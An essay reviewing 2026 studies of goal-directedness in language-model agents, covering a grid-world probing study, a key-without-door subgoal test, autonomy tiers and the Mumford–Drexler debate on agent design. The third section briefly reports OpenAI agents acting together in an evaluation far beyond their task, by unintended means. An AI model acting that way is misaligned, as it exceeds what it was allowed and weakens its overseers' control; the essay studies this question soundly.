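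In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, navigate a grid of squares. They also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity. These programs recovered a rough map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans of several moves. The agent's moves broadly fitted this map, which suggests that some of its mistakes came from errors in the map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

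### A key without a door

In one version of the grid, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. Another version had the key but no door, and the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs.

The two versions illustrate the difference between a subgoal and a final goal. A subgoal matters only because it helps to achieve something else, so an agent with the key as a subgoal should stop pursuing it when there is no door, whereas an agent with the key as a final goal would continue. The 17 per cent hardly shows that keys were a final goal for the agent, because it may have learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having. A better test would make the useless key hard to reach and see whether the agent still went for it.

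The same distinction applies to much more serious behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted together in an evaluation in ways that went far beyond their task. An agent can do this while still pursuing its assigned task, by means nobody intended. Such an agent is dangerous, perhaps as dangerous as one with its own aims, but it hasn't necessarily chosen a new final goal. To show that it had, researchers would have to remove the original task, or offer an easier way to complete it, and find that the agent carried on anyway.

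Even a lasting aim might not be the agent's own choice. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish systems that can keep going without help from systems whose actions come from what they have individually learned. A "self-driving laboratory", for example, forms and tests hypotheses without people, but people have decided that it will do research. Similarly, if every copy of a model pursued the same unrequested aim, the aim would most likely come from its training. It would be a stronger sign of choice if two identical copies had different experiences, then settled on different aims, and each kept its aim even when that meant giving something up.

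None of these experiments has shown an agent doing anything like choosing its own goals. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks learning systems by autonomy in five tiers, and only systems in the top tier set their own research goals. It places current agents in the lowest tier, with some signs of the second, where a system decides what to learn from. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were attempting the fourth, where a system designs its own investigation of someone else's question. But the lack of evidence is a weak reason to conclude that agents can't choose goals, because almost every test starts by giving them one.

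### Does useful AI need agency of its own?

In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026), the mathematician David Mumford argues that an AI which takes over an employee's job has to act in the world, plan with colleagues and understand what they want. People take about 20 years to develop these abilities, as the connections between the frontal lobes, which handle planning, and the rest of the brain mature. Mumford compares a language model to the back of the brain and thinks the front is missing.

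His solution is to connect one language model to many separately trained agents. Each agent would start as an apprentice, get to know its colleagues and remember its mistakes. He calls this a Shesha architecture, after the many-headed serpent of Hindu mythology. He warns against agents without this apprenticeship by retelling a trial in which Anthropic put an AI in charge of an office vending machine. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and the AI ordered a stock of cubes that nobody bought.

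Drexler argues the opposite, that separate AI services under human direction can be just as capable and are easier to manage. The results of Kirgis and colleagues fit his view quite well for now, because the agents were excellent engineers but needed someone with better judgement to choose the direction. Coding agents also already carry out long sequences of actions without a separate component like the frontal lobe, which weakens Mumford's comparison with the brain and his doubt that deep learning is suited to choosing such sequences.

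Mumford and Drexler disagree less about goals than they seem to. Mumford defines agency as the power to act in the real world, and his office assistant would still serve the company's aims. His image of many heads on one body resembles Drexler's many services built from one model. The main difference is that each of Mumford's agents would keep its own history and plans for years, while Drexler would leave the lasting plans to people.

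A company could compare agents that have long memories and continuing responsibilities with a set of separate services, giving both the same models and the same amount of staff time. If the agents did the work much better and people had no more trouble controlling them, Drexler would be wrong that agents add little. Mumford would be wrong if the services could handle a whole job, including difficult colleagues and changing priorities, with people making only occasional decisions. Mumford's architecture would be unnecessary if an ordinary model that keeps notes could learn how the office works in a few months.
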